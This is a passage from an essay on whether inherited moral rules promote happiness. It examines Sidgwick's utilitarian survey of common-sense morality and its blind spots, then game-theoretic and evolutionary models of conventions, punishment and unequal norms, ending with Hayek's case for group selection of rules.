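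Common opinion matches utility most closely on promises. Sidgwick held that breaking a promise does harm by disappointing expectations and by weakening everyone's reliance on other people's word. This explains why people blame a man more for breaking a promise that others have acted on than for breaking a pledge to give up drink. It also explains why a promise seems less binding once circumstances have changed a great deal, since keeping it would no longer satisfy the expectation it first created. Most people think that a promise lapses if keeping it would injure the person who received it, but they are unsure whether it lapses if keeping it would do extreme harm to the person who made it.

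Sidgwick argued that the rules of chastity are useful even though they condemn acts whose immediate effect is often pleasure. They protect marriage, which he thought necessary for bringing up children. If nobody disapproved of sex outside marriage, he argued, men would have less reason to accept the burdens of a family. He also explained why people feel so strongly about purity but define it so vaguely. Because the sexual impulse is powerful, the feeling against it has to be powerful too, and has to extend to dress and language, where no exact boundary is necessary.

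### Two disclaimers

Sidgwick thought it enough to point out "some manifest felicific tendency" in each of the existing rules, without trying to show that they produce more happiness than any others would. A perfect match with utilitarianism would even have been awkward for him, because if common morality always gave the best answer, becoming a utilitarian would make no practical difference.

He also denied that people had worked out the rules by observing their consequences. Aristotle, for example, recorded that the Greeks recognised the virtue of courage only in war. Sidgwick's explanation was that a Greek's happiness depended heavily on the survival of his city, which enemies often threatened, but Aristotle did not offer it. Sidgwick called utilitarianism "the adult and not the germinal form of Morality", because the further back he looked, the less he found people connecting their rules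 with happiness. Early peoples seemed to admire a fine character much as they admired any other beauty, and to obey custom because they feared the gods.

This seriously weakens Mill's comparison with the almanac, because Sidgwick found little sign that anyone had been trying to predict happiness. He did accept, as part of the truth, a theory of how moral rules could arise without that intention. In this theory, people dislike what has hurt or frightened them or hurt those close to them, and they fear the anger of their neighbours, their chief and their gods. They copy one another and teach their children, until everyone shares the same dislikes and nobody remembers where they came from. Rules that arise this way reflect some experience of pleasure and pain, but nobody has sorted or checked that experience.

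### Why the rules go wrong

Sidgwick therefore refused to accept common morality as the best available guide to happiness. He listed several causes that must have led it astray.

Sidgwick took the first from Smith. If we approve of actions because we share the feeling behind them, we may approve of harmful ones. Someone watching a man avenge an insult may share his anger and also pity his victim, and the resulting rule may be a compromise, such as allowing duels under strict conditions. A utilitarian would be unlikely to choose that as the best rule about insults.

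Even if moral feelings came entirely from experience of pleasure and pain, they would be only as accurate as the average person's picture of the consequences. Sidgwick thought this picture had always been badly distorted. People sympathise with far fewer beings than their actions affect. They have known little about causes, so they have often blamed the wrong thing for their troubles and adopted the wrong moral remedy. Where people defer to rank, they may approve of whatever pleases their superiors. False religions have shaped many codes, and a religious teacher with unusual sensitivities may have passed them on to millions of followers who would never have felt them otherwise.

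A rule that once suited its society may also stop suiting it when circumstances change. Sidgwick added that this could happen without any outward change, if a common impulse weakened slightly and the strict rule restraining it then did more harm than good. He thought that rivalry between communities would have removed some harmful rules, but far from all.

To show that these causes had actually operated, Sidgwick pointed to history. The codes of other ages and countries have defects that are obvious to us, but most of the people who lived by those codes did not see the defects because they were used to them. We are used to our own code, so it very probably has defects that we do not see. This argument does not depend on any theory of how morality arose, and the century after Sidgwick's death in 1900 gave it a great deal of support.

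Sidgwick concluded that utilitarians had an "unavoidable duty" to revise the rules thoroughly. But the summary of the next chapters in his book's table of contents describes it as idle to construct a new code on any basis other than existing morality. In his view, the utilitarian should support the common rules in general and correct them in detail. Even when there is a good case for breaking down an established rule, the general reasons against doing so may outweigh it.

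### Exceptions and secrecy

A utilitarian who accepts a rule may still think that he should sometimes break it. Sidgwick pointed out that most such exceptions are really better rules. Suppose that someone asks a voter how he voted in a secret ballot, and the voter lies. Lying is usually wrong because it misleads people and weakens their trust in one another. Here misleading the questioner is good, and if people stop trusting all statements about votes, that helps keep the ballot secret. These reasons apply to every voter, so the liar is following a more complicated rule about truth-telling, one he can want everyone to follow.

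Other exceptions do good only if few people make them. Sidgwick compared them to crossing a bridge that can bear one traveller but would collapse under an army. Celibacy is an accepted example. If everyone were celibate, the human race would end, but people don't object to a few remaining single because they know that most will not.

Whether the traveller's reasoning is sound depends on what he knows. Suppose that trust in a town collapses once 100 people a year lie about their debts, and that the collapse reduces total happiness by 10,000 units. If he knows that only 10 people lie, he can add one more lie without any real danger of a collapse. If he has no idea how many people lie, and has a 1% chance of being the hundredth, his lie causes an expected loss of 100 units.

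Sidgwick thought lying differed from celibacy in another way. People would still want to marry if everyone agreed that they may stay single, but they refrain from lying largely because they believe it is wrong, and this belief would fade if everyone agreed that anyone might lie when he liked. So a person can rely on other people's honesty to make his own lie harmless only if they don't share his opinion about lying. Sidgwick thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure enough of this to act on it.

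Sidgwick reached a conclusion that he called paradoxical. On utilitarian principles, it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and to recommend in private what would be wrong to recommend in public. Most people reject this idea, and Sidgwick thought it useful that they do, because public disapproval cannot restrain conduct that nobody knows about, and people who hide what they do become less truthful. So he thought the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself be kept fairly secret. In his view, a utilitarian might even hope that ordinary people would reject utilitarianism, if they would calculate consequences badly.

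Bernard Williams later called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. The phrase suggests a practical difficulty as well as an unattractive attitude. Nobody appoints the enlightened few who may safely make exceptions, so they have to appoint themselves, and people who want to break a rule are poor judges of whether they belong among them. Sidgwick saw a similar problem in professions that relax ordinary moral rules for their own members. He thought most of these relaxations suited the members more than the public, and that a utilitarian should usually try to get the ordinary rule enforced.

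Sidgwick chose openness in his own life, resigning his Cambridge fellowship in 1869 because he could no longer honestly meet its religious requirements. The philosopher Alan Donagan argued that Sidgwick's reasoning about the resignation was not utilitarian. Hooker (2000) replied in *Sidgwick and Common–Sense Morality* that Sidgwick's utilitarianism allowed and even encouraged people to think in non-utilitarian terms, and that the resignation seems in any case to have had good results.

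### Could any rule have failed?

Sidgwick found some good in every important rule he examined. This is strong evidence for the rules only if he would have judged a bad rule differently, and his treatment of the sexual double standard makes that doubtful.

Victorians blamed unchaste women much more than unchaste men. Sidgwick observed that if blame depended on guilt, men would have been blamed more, since the man usually acted more deliberately and had persuaded the woman, who more often acted from a better motive than lust. He argued that only utility could explain why women were blamed more. If wives were unfaithful, men could not be sure which children were theirs, and this would undermine family life. He thought that unfaithful men harmed families but did not threaten the family as an institution. He did not approve of male unchastity, and he held that the best kind of love between the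 sexes requires both to value chastity. But he defended the severe social exclusion of unchaste women because he thought it kept prostitutes apart from the rest and stopped other women from following their example.

This argument includes the security of husbands and the stability of families but omits the considerable suffering of the women whom society cast out. From 1864, for example, the authorities in some garrison towns could compel women they suspected of prostitution to undergo medical examination, but the law made no such demand of the men. If the harsher blame made 1,000 husbands better off by 3 units each through greater security, and 100 women worse off by 40 units each, the rule would obviously tend to make husbands happy but would leave everyone together 1,000 units worse off.

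When Sidgwick argued that only utility could account for the double standard, he did not consider a rival explanation. On this view, the rule existed because men made the law and led public opinion, and it suited them. Mill had explained much of common morality in this way, and Sidgwick could have done so too, since his own list of distorting causes included narrow sympathies and deference to superiors. When he discussed justice, he mentioned the claim, quoted by Plato, that laws serve the interests of rulers. He conceded that there had usually been plausible evidence for it, then said that the habit of obeying laws is obviously useful. He was right about the habit, but its usefulness does not tell us whether a particular law is useful.

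The case of the tradesman shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. Sidgwick noted that we admire candour in most people but do not expect a shopkeeper to point out the defects of his goods, and he took this as one of many differences in our moral judgments that match differences in usefulness. Elsewhere he gave a reason for letting a buyer or seller profit from superior knowledge: otherwise people would have less reason to acquire it, and society would be poorer. That reason applies to a merchant who has studied the market, but not to a shopkeeper who knows that a kettle leaks, because he has done no research that deserves a reward.

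The opposite rule would have passed just as easily. If shopkeepers had to point out defects, fewer people would take home leaking kettles, and customers would trust shops more. When a rule and its opposite both have some tendency to promote happiness, we learn very little about which one a society should have by finding that tendency in either. Sidgwick also said that the differences he described match "real or apparent" differences in usefulness, so a rule could count as a success if it only seemed useful to the people who held it.

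Sidgwick examined some other rules even less. In Book III, he listed the people to whom everyone would agree that we owe special kindness. After parents, children, friends, neighbours and fellow-countrymen, he added that "perhaps" we owe more to people of our own race than to those of others. In Book IV, he defended the duties to family and friends and remarked that similar reasoning would probably apply to the other duties of affection. That reasoning would easily support racial preference, since people often feel more warmly towards those who resemble them, come to expect favours from their own kind, and know more about one another's needs. These three arguments leave out the effects on the people whom the preference excludes.

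Coverture would also have passed. Its defenders said it protected affection, and both spouses had formed expectations under it. Sidgwick's survey even reflected it. When he explained why the rich should not simply give their surplus to the poor, he said that happiness is greatest when adults expect to depend on their own resources, adding in brackets "except married women". The exception remained in the 1907 edition, twenty-five years after Parliament had let wives keep their property.

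Sidgwick admitted that history contains moral errors, but he thought that we can often find a "germ" of utilitarianism even in these, because the error may exaggerate a useful feeling, extend it to the wrong cases or preserve it after its usefulness has ended. With these explanations available, hardly any rule could be a counterexample to the claim that common morality is unconsciously utilitarian. Even what Hume called the "monkish virtues" could count as an exaggeration of temperance.

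His judgement of a particular rule can fail, though, when we check the survey against his list of causes. People who make promises also receive them, so they can see both sides without unusually wide sympathy, and they soon see what happens when someone breaks his word. Deference to rank and religious authority are not needed to explain why people value promises. The subordination of wives does badly on the same check, because husbands had the power, wives depended on their favour, and the bride promised in church to obey. Sidgwick's work makes this check possible, but he did not apply it to his own society's rules about women.

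### What the survey was for

One defence of Sidgwick is that he never intended the survey as a test, though scholars disagree about its purpose. John Rawls read Sidgwick as arguing that utilitarianism is right because it fits our considered moral opinions better than its rivals. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, rejected this reading. On his account, Sidgwick justified utilitarianism by appeal to self-evident principles, above all that a rational person must aim at good generally and not merely at some part of it, and common morality provides no evidence for utilitarianism.

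*Sidgwick's Ethics* (Skelton, 2025) treats the argument against common-sense morality and the argument for utilitarianism as separate topics. If Skelton is right, Sidgwick at least did not argue in a circle, using common morality to support utilitarianism and then utilitarianism to approve of common morality. Separating the arguments also helps explain how he could argue against common morality in Book III and in favour of it in Book IV. In Book III Sidgwick showed that the common rules are not self-evident truths, because people agree on them only while they stay vague, but a rule that is not self-evident can still guide ordinary people well.

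This defence protects Sidgwick's case for utilitarianism, but it adds no evidence about whether inherited rules produce happiness. Anyone who already accepts that happiness matters and wants to answer that question has to rely on Sidgwick's claims about the effects of families, promises and penalties for unchastity. He supported these claims only with his own observations, though he was a very careful observer.

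Hooker and Hurka object instead to Sidgwick's picture of how ordinary people think. Hooker suggested that common morality is more appealing if we read its rules as pro tanto, meaning that each gives a reason for or against an act that can be outweighed. W. D. Ross developed this idea in 1930, calling such duties "prima facie". On this reading, a man who has promised to meet a friend but helps the victims of an accident instead does the right thing, but the promise still counts, and he may owe his friend something for breaking it.

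Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argued that Sidgwick overlooked this possibility. Sidgwick usually wrote as if anyone who was not a utilitarian must hold that some acts are wrong whatever happens. So when he found that ordinary people take consequences into account, he concluded that they judge only by consequences. Hurka gave counterexamples. Suppose you have harmed someone, and you can now either give him a certain benefit or give a stranger a slightly larger one. A utilitarian who looked only at the two benefits would help the stranger, but most people think the person you harmed comes first, unless you could save the stranger's life. Most people also accept lying to an invalid for a large benefit but not for a tiny one.

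A defender of Sidgwick could reply that a sensible utilitarian would teach exactly these opinions. If people could make up for injuring one person by helping another, they would have less reason to be careful, and everyone would feel less safe. It also makes sense for people to require a large benefit before they accept a lie if the liar is often mistaken. The woman in the earlier example was right on only 4 of the 13.5 occasions when she thought she had found an exception. Her breaking the rule does more good than harm overall only if a justified breach does at least about 2.4 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm.

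The reply shows that such rules could be useful, but not that people hold them because they are useful. People's opinions also fit Hurka's account, on which they simply think that promises, past injuries and honesty matter in themselves. But the rules can do good whatever people's reasons for holding them, and Hurka's objection does not rule out that they do.

Hurka also noticed that Sidgwick hardly discussed the rule that many philosophers now regard as the centre of common morality, that it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help him. Sidgwick mentioned the duty not to cause others pain only briefly, and said that only the utilitarian formula could set its limits. Most people disagree. They think it wrong to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, though they may think it permissible to kill one person if that is the only way to save a million. A survey of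 how far common rules promote happiness should have examined this rule at length, because here common morality explicitly requires people to accept the worse result. Perhaps people who allowed such killings would make so many mistakes, and frighten one another so much, that the strict rule does more good, a possibility that Sidgwick's method was well suited to examine.

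## Models of how rules arise and persist, from Hume to game theory

Sidgwick found little sign that people had worked out their moral rules by observing what made them happy. The rules could still do good if some other process tended to produce good ones. David Hume had described such a process more than a century earlier, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), for the rule that people should leave one another's possessions alone.

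### Hume on property

Hume pointed out that a lion has the strength to get the large amount of meat it needs, but humans are not naturally equipped to get the food, clothes and shelter they need. They make up for this by living in society, where they can combine their strength, specialise in different work and help one another through bad luck.

Living together is difficult because possessions are scarce and easy to take. Nobody can steal another person's peace of mind, and injuring a neighbour's body does not make the attacker stronger, but a thief can use a stolen coat as well as its owner could. Generosity does not solve the problem. Hume thought that most people's kind affections, taken together, outweigh their selfishness, and he noted that men who control a household's money usually spend most of it on their wives and children. But he thought such affection was almost as great a threat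 to a large society as selfishness, because it sets families against one another. If everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves, or if everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would have thought of property.

Hume concluded that only self-interest was strong enough to restrain self-interest. Each person notices that he will do better by leaving other people's goods alone, as long as they leave his alone. When people have shown one another that they see this, they begin to act on it. Hume called this a convention rather than a promise, because he thought promises themselves depend on conventions. Two men rowing a boat pull together without having promised each other anything. The rule about possessions "acquires force by a slow progression", as people repeatedly find out what trouble comes from breaking it and grow more confident that others have learned the same lesson.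 Hume thought languages and money developed in this way too.

In this account, each person keeps the rule because it serves him when others keep it, not because he aims at the general good. Since this is true of everyone, the rule serves them all. The benefit comes from the general practice, and a single act may do harm, as in Hume's example of a good man who returns a great fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot". Hume also admitted that it would be better if everyone owned whatever suited him best. But people would quarrel endlessly over what suited whom, so the rule has to ignore suitability. This is a new reason to accept the guidance claim, that people do more good by following a rule than by judging each case. If they judged each case, even people with good judgement would reopen the quarrels that the rule exists to prevent.

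Hume claimed that every individual is better off with property than in the "savage and solitary condition" that he thought people would fall into without it. If so, the argument supports the usefulness claim very strongly, but like Moore's it favours no particular property rule. Hume remarked that married people lose the distinction between "mine" and "thine", though in the English law of his day it was mainly the wife's property that became the husband's.

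In a small group, people can see that theft threatens the arrangement they all depend on. Hume thought that people in a nation lose sight of this when they are tempted to steal, but they still notice when someone robs them, and they sympathise with other victims. They therefore come to disapprove of theft in general, including their own. Parents, politicians and concern for reputation strengthen this disapproval. The rule is then what social scientists call a social norm, which people follow partly because others follow it and expect them to.

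### Rules as equilibria

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used game theory to make Hume's idea precise. One of his examples came from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, each got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents adopted the rule that the original caller should call back. Lewis counted a regularity like this as a convention when nearly everyone follows it, expects others to follow it, and wants to follow it as long as they do, although a different regularity could have worked.

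The Oberlin rule is an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by being the only person to depart from it. A rule that the person who received the call should ring back would be an equally good equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, and people may reach one rather than another by accident.

The economist Robert Sugden applied this approach to property in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). He started from a game of conflict. Suppose two villagers both want a pile of driftwood worth 10. If one insists and the other gives way, they get 10 and 0. If both give way, they split the wood and get 5 each. If both insist, they fight, and each loses 5. When nothing distinguishes the villagers, the only stable pattern is for people to insist half the time, which gives each villager 2.5 on average.

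The villagers do better if they follow the rule that whoever found the wood keeps it. Neither the finder nor the latecomer gains by breaking it, because a latecomer who insisted would lose 5 and a finder who gave way would get 5 instead of 10. If each villager is the finder half the time, each gets 5 on average, twice as much as before. Sugden later described a real rule of this kind from a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. The first person on a stretch of shore after a high tide could gather the driftwood into piles, and if he put two stones on top of a pile, everyone treated it as his.

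A rule that the latecomer keeps the wood would also be an equilibrium, though people would soon stop gathering wood. Sugden thought rules based on possession spread because people easily notice who has something and seldom disagree about it. He thought such rules acquire moral force because people resent anyone who breaks them. He did not think this made them the best rules available.

### How a worse rule survives

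Some equilibria are worse for everyone than others. Suppose traders in a town exaggerate the quality of their goods, and a new rule would require them to describe their goods candidly. Two traders who follow the new rule gain 10 each from a deal. Two who exaggerate gain 7 each, because they have to spend time checking each other's claims. If a candid trader meets an exaggerator, the exaggerator gets 6 and the candid trader gets 0, because the exaggerator discounts the honest description as if it were a boast.

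Let p be the share of traders who follow the new rule. A candid trader can expect 10p from a deal. A trader who exaggerates can expect 6p + 7(1 − p), or 7 − p. The candid trader does better only if 10p is greater than 7 − p, so p must be more than 7/11, or about 64%.

| Share of traders who are candid | Average gain from candour | Average gain from exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7 |
| 40% | 4 | 6.6 |
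| 64% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 80% | 8 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 6 |

Every trader may know that they would all be better off if everyone were candid, and still have good reason to exaggerate. If 40% became candid, those traders would be worse off for it, and most would probably go back to exaggerating.

A trader who cared only about the total good would switch sooner. A deal produces 20 in total between two candid traders, 14 between two exaggerators and 6 between one of each, so candour produces more once p, the share of candid traders, exceeds 4/11, or about 36%. Below that share, even a benevolent trader does more good in each deal by following the worse rule, unless his example leads others to switch. The guidance claim is then true of a rule that is far from the best available.

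These thresholds are a problem for Hume's slow progression, because a rule can grow gradually only if the first people to follow it don't lose too much. Hume recognised that one person's honesty could be "pernicious in every respect" if nobody imitated it. He thought the obstacle was small for property, since the rule is so simple that any parent has to establish it to keep peace among the children. But a whole family can change its habits in an afternoon, which a town can't do. Twenty candid traders could avoid the difficulty if they managed to deal only with one another, since each would get 10 immediately, whatever the rest of the town did.

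### Which rule lasts in the long run

People also make mistakes and try things out, and enough of this could push a town past the threshold. The economist H. Peyton Young modeled this process in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). Different people play the same game over and over, each choosing the best reply to what they know of others' past choices, but occasionally someone makes a mistake. Young proved that when mistakes are rare, one equilibrium will typically prevail almost all the time in the long run.

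In games like the traders', with two people, two choices and two equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails. This is the rule with the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to follow either rule. Against such a partner, candour gives an average of 5 and exaggeration 6.5, so exaggeration prevails even though it is the worse rule.

Suppose each trader judges by the last ten deals he knows of. If everyone exaggerates, he will switch to candour only if at least seven of the ten deals show it by mistake. If everyone is candid, four mistaken exaggerations are enough to make him switch. When one trader in a hundred makes a mistake, the chance of seven or more mistakes in ten deals is about one in a trillion, while the chance of four or more is about one in 500,000. So the town can drift into the worse rule, exaggeration, far more easily than it can drift out.

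The better rule would prevail if mismatched traders both got 0. Against a partner equally likely to be candid or to exaggerate, candour would still give 5 on average, but exaggeration would give only 3.5. So whether accidents favour the better rule depends on how followers of each rule do when they meet, as well as on how good each rule is when everyone follows it. Rules such as honesty are at a disadvantage if dishonest people gain from dealing with honest ones.

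Young's result applies to the very long run. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites work by the economist Glenn Ellison showing that people can take an enormously long time to move from one equilibrium to another through random errors, though the move can be faster if it can happen in small steps. At a hundred deals a day, the traders would take tens of millions of years to make enough mistakes to become candid. Until then, the town's rule depends on where it started.

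The result also depends on how often people make mistakes under each rule. Bergin and Lipman, whose proof the same paper describes, showed that any of the stable patterns can prevail if the mistake rates are chosen suitably. For example, traders who are unhappy with exaggeration might experiment with candour one time in ten, while candid traders still lapse only one time in a hundred. The chance that seven or more of ten traders are candid at once would then be about one in 110,000, and candour would become the more durable rule. This may be a reason to expect improvement, but only if dissatisfied people experiment more. *Muddling Through* sets out another model of noisy learning, in which either the better equilibrium or a risk-dominant one can prevail, depending on the conditions. None of these models gives a general reason to believe the improvement claim, that a society's rules tend to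 do more good over time.

### Punishment can maintain almost any rule

Rowing is an easier case than property because a man who stops rowing makes the boat turn in circles and suffers too, while a thief in an honest town gets richer and the town carries on. Thomas Hobbes had concluded that people need a state to make and enforce property rules. Hume thought people could see the advantage of such rules for themselves, and Pomona College's *Hume on Conventions* (2023) compares this with his view of the rowers. But he later described a "sensible knave" who keeps the rules except when breaking them is safe and profitable. People who want to restrain the knave have to make theft leave him worse off.

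In 1992, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson argued in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* that punishment can sustain cooperation or any other behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. Suppose that obeying a rule lowers a person's payoff by 2, and that each of his 30 neighbours will lower it by 0.1 if he breaks the rule, perhaps by refusing small favours. He would lose 3 by breaking the rule and only 2 by obeying it, so he obeys. He would obey as long as more than 20 of them punished violators.

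The calculation doesn't include the effects of the rule. The rule might require everyone to help repair the flood bank, wear a painful collar, or turn away strangers who ask for food. If the collar does nobody any good, the 31 people lose a total of 62 each time they all wear it, but no one gains by taking it off alone.

Punishing takes effort too. If punishing a violator lowers a neighbour's payoff by 0.05, he would do better to obey the rule and leave the punishing to others. If everyone reasoned like this, nobody would punish and the rule would collapse. Boyd and Richerson answered that people might also punish those who fail to punish. A neighbour who stayed out of it would save 0.05 and lose up to 3. But somebody must also punish the people who fail to punish him, and so on without end.

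Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, thought it unrealistic that people would punish rule-breakers, then punish those who fail to punish them, and so on for ever. They proposed a solution based on how people learn. In their model, people tend to copy whoever is doing best, but they also have a slight tendency to copy the majority. When everyone means to obey, violations happen only by mistake, so punishers rarely have to act and are hardly worse off than people who never punish. The slight tendency to copy the majority is then enough to keep people punishing.

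Henrich and Boyd's formula shows that only a slight tendency to copy the majority is needed to sustain punishment. They measure this tendency on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that people copy only the successful. Without punishment, it has to be above 0.5 to keep people obeying a costly rule, which they thought very unlikely because no new practice could spread in such a society. In a group of 30 where punishing costs 0.05, each punisher imposes a loss of 0.1, and people break the rule by mistake one time in a hundred, the tendency needed to keep people punishing violators is about 0.005. If people also punish those who fail to punish, the tendency needed at that second stage is only about 0.0015, and it shrinks with every further stage. Once people reliably punish at the last stage, the threat of punishment keeps people punishing at the stage before it, and so on back to obeying the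 rule itself.

Copying and punishment can also work together when neither would be enough alone. If obeying meant giving up 4, a punishment of 3 would not make a purely calculating person obey, but people would still obey if the pull of the majority were a little above 0.2. Henrich and Boyd suggested that this might be why people queue, vote and pay more tax than fear of the penalties would explain.

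Henrich and Boyd wrote about rules that benefit the group, but the benefit plays no part in keeping people obedient. Everyone shares it equally, including those who disobey, so it cancels out when a person compares obeying with disobeying. A harm that everyone shared equally would also cancel out, so a harmful rule would be just as stable.

Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, also showed that norms that make both the individual and the group worse off can be stable. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* (2022) presents a model in which harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because a norm's evolution depends on how much a person loses by following it. Its examples of harmful norms include honour killing and wasteful gift-giving. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female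 genital cutting among the practices that punishment and reputation can maintain.

The conclusion that punishment can maintain "anything and everything" depends on people punishing for reasons unconnected with the effects of the rule. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this conclusion premature. It describes an earlier model from the same 1992 paper, in which people punish only those who do not contribute, and a substantial amount of cooperation survives. It also questions whether real people punish neighbours who cooperate but fail to punish. If people punish because they benefit from the extra work the offender then does, nobody has a reason to enforce a rule that benefits no one, and the painful collar should disappear.

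The disagreement is about how people behave, and no model can settle it. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) notes that people in experiments and in the field punish non-cooperators even when they will never deal with them again, so immediate gain can't be the whole explanation. But even if people punished only for gain, some bad rules would survive, because slave-owners gained from punishing slaves who ran away and husbands from punishing disobedient wives.

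### Unequal conventions between groups

In the driftwood game, the villagers avoided fights by noticing who had found the wood, but they could have used any difference that both of them could see. Suppose they adopted the rule that when a man and a woman want the same wood, the man insists and the woman gives way. He gets 10 and she gets 0. If she insisted, they would fight and she would lose 5, so she does best to give way, and he then does best to insist. The rule is therefore an equilibrium. It also passes the test of usefulness, since it produces 10 in total where people without any rule would get only 5 between them. But a woman who would have averaged 2.5 with no rule gets nothing, so Hume's claim that every individual gains from a settled rule of property is false here.

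In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor used models of this kind to explain why social categories so often go with inequality. Many tasks go best when people do different things. If one person has to fetch water while another cooks, a couple can avoid confusion by following a rule about which sex does which. O'Connor argued that categories such as gender therefore help people coordinate, but also make unequal arrangements possible, because one role may be much better than the other. In her models, inequality can arise without prejudice, as long as people notice which group others belong to and learn what benefits them.

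She also considered bargaining in which two people divide 10 and each asks for 4, 5 or 6. If their demands total more than 10, both get nothing. Someone who asks for 4 always gets it, but someone who asks for 5 gets nothing if the other person asks for 6. If more than a fifth of men ask women for 6, a woman does better on average to ask for 4 than for 5. Once more than five-sixths of women ask for 4, a man does best to ask for 6. The two groups can settle into a stable arrangement in which men always get 6 and women 4, even if men split equally with men and women with women.

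The total is 10 in either case, so someone who counted only total resources would find nothing wrong with the unequal split. A utilitarian could object that a unit of income usually does more for someone who has less, but the loss would be small if the shares were 6 and 4. The case against the arrangement is much stronger if women have to accept the smaller share every time resources are divided.

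Minorities may be especially vulnerable. If a tenth of a town belongs to a minority and people meet at random, a minority member meets majority members nine times as often as a majority member meets minority members, so the minority learns faster how to deal with the other group. At the start, when nobody knows what to expect, each demand might be equally common. Asking for 4 then brings in 4 on average, asking for 5 brings in 3.3, and asking for 6 brings in 2. The minority therefore learns to ask for 4, and the majority later learns that it can ask for 6 when dealing with them. Here the difference in numbers alone creates the disadvantage, but the result depends on which demands are possible. If they were 1, 5 and 9, asking for 1 would bring in the least, so the minority would not begin by asking for it.

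Wealth has a similar effect. Suppose a man who fails to reach agreement still has 3 to live on, while a woman has nothing. Asking for 6 is then less risky for him, and he does better by it once two-thirds of women ask for 4, rather than five-sixths. Coverture gave husbands this kind of advantage.

An unequal convention can also collapse. If more than a sixth of women asked for 5 instead of 4, men would do better to ask for 5 as well. But each woman who did this while men were still asking for 6 would get 0 instead of 4. In a village with 12 women, three would be enough. Among 1,200 women, more than 200 would have to ask for 5 at about the same time, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. The larger the disadvantaged group, the more it needs organisation, or a law that changes everyone's position at once.

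### What a rule's survival shows

Suppose that half of a society's rules are useful and half are harmful, and that 90% of the useful ones last for two centuries but only 60% of the harmful ones do. Then 60% of the rules that last are useful, so a rule's age is weak evidence in its favour. If people punish violators so reliably that 90% of the harmful rules also last, age is no evidence that a rule is useful.

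People's reasons for enforcing a rule help show whether it does any good. A trader who stops lending to a man who doesn't pay his debts is protecting his own money, and he would do it even if none of his neighbours cared. His refusal is evidence that unpaid debts do harm, because he has suffered from one or expects to. A woman who shuns a disobedient wife may do so only because her own friends would otherwise shun her. In that case her behaviour is evidence only that she fears her friends, who may themselves be acting out of fear of one another. Everyone in such a group could enforce a rule that each privately thinks is pointless.

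Even when nobody punishes violations, a rule's survival does not show that it is the best available. The exaggerating traders don't punish candour, but a lone candid trader still loses because his customers reasonably expect him to exaggerate. No amount of experience with lone candid traders would teach the town how well it would do if everyone were candid. The models support Mill's complaint in *The Subjection of Women* that nobody had tried equality. They also suggest that a real trial would need enough people to change together, preferably in a place where they mostly deal with one another.

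If a rule has lasted a long time, it did not destroy the society that kept it. That excludes the most disastrous rules, but a rule that lasts may still cause a great deal of misery. Its survival is also no evidence of how it affects people outside the society, such as the strangers whom everyone refuses to feed.

A rule's survival would be better evidence that it has good consequences if good equilibria tended to replace bad ones. Henrich and Boyd acknowledged that a group in which nobody cooperates and nobody punishes is also stable in their model, and that the model does not explain why most groups should end up cooperating. To explain this, they turned to competition between groups, as Hayek had. Groups whose members cooperate would produce more, grow faster and field larger armies, and their neighbours would copy them.

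## Competition between groups: Hayek's argument and its tests

Sidgwick had already asked how far such competition could correct a society's morals. He reasoned that a moral habit that made a community less likely to survive would tend to die out with the community. He accepted that this must have limited the errors he had listed, but he did not think it could have made the surviving rules good ones.

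One reason was that a bad rule is only one of many things that can harm a community. Suppose that droughts, epidemics and raids destroy 10 communities in every 100 each generation, and that a harmful custom raises the figure to 11 for communities that have it. The survivors split to fill the empty land, and the new communities keep the old customs. The ratio of communities with the custom to those without it then falls by about 1% a generation, so it takes 62 generations, or some 1,500 years, to halve. If the custom raised the figure to 30, the ratio would halve in less than three generations. Sidgwick made the same exception for extremely bad rules.

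He also relied on his distinction between preserving a community and making it happy, and on the danger that rules outlast the conditions they suited. Among herders who have no courts, a duty to avenge a brother may deter murderers. Once a government sets up courts, the same duty only adds to the killing, but people who grew up with it will not immediately stop feeling it.

### Rules that nobody understood

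Hayek developed the same idea much further over almost thirty years. In *Freedom, Reason, and Tradition*, a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he credited Hume, Adam Smith and their Scottish contemporaries with discovering that useful institutions can grow out of the acts of many people who never planned them. At that stage he argued that habits and institutions spread mainly because people copied the successful ones. Later he put more weight on the growth of whole groups.

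In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek started from the small bands in which human instincts evolved. Their members knew one another, shared the same aims and helped one another, but not outsiders. He thought these instincts still attract people and remain useful among family and friends, but cannot organise the lives of millions of strangers.

Strangers cooperate through other rules, above all those about private property, contract, honesty and trade. A shepherd who hears that the price of wool has risen may keep more sheep without knowing that a new mill abroad needs the wool. This works only if people can decide what to do with their own property and can rely on contracts. Hayek argued that no central authority could gather all the knowledge that millions of owners use.

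The rules often offend the older instincts. A dealer who stores grain in autumn and sells it at a high price in spring looks heartless to his hungry neighbours, although he might not have stored any without the hope of profit. Hayek thought that most people disliked such rules and could not see what good they did, so they could not have adopted the rules for their benefits. He wrote in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979) that groups took up the practices for "unknown and perhaps purely accidental reasons" (quoted in Caldwell 2000, *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*). In his account, groups with these practices could feed more people, so they had more children, took in outsiders, and displaced or absorbed the groups without them.

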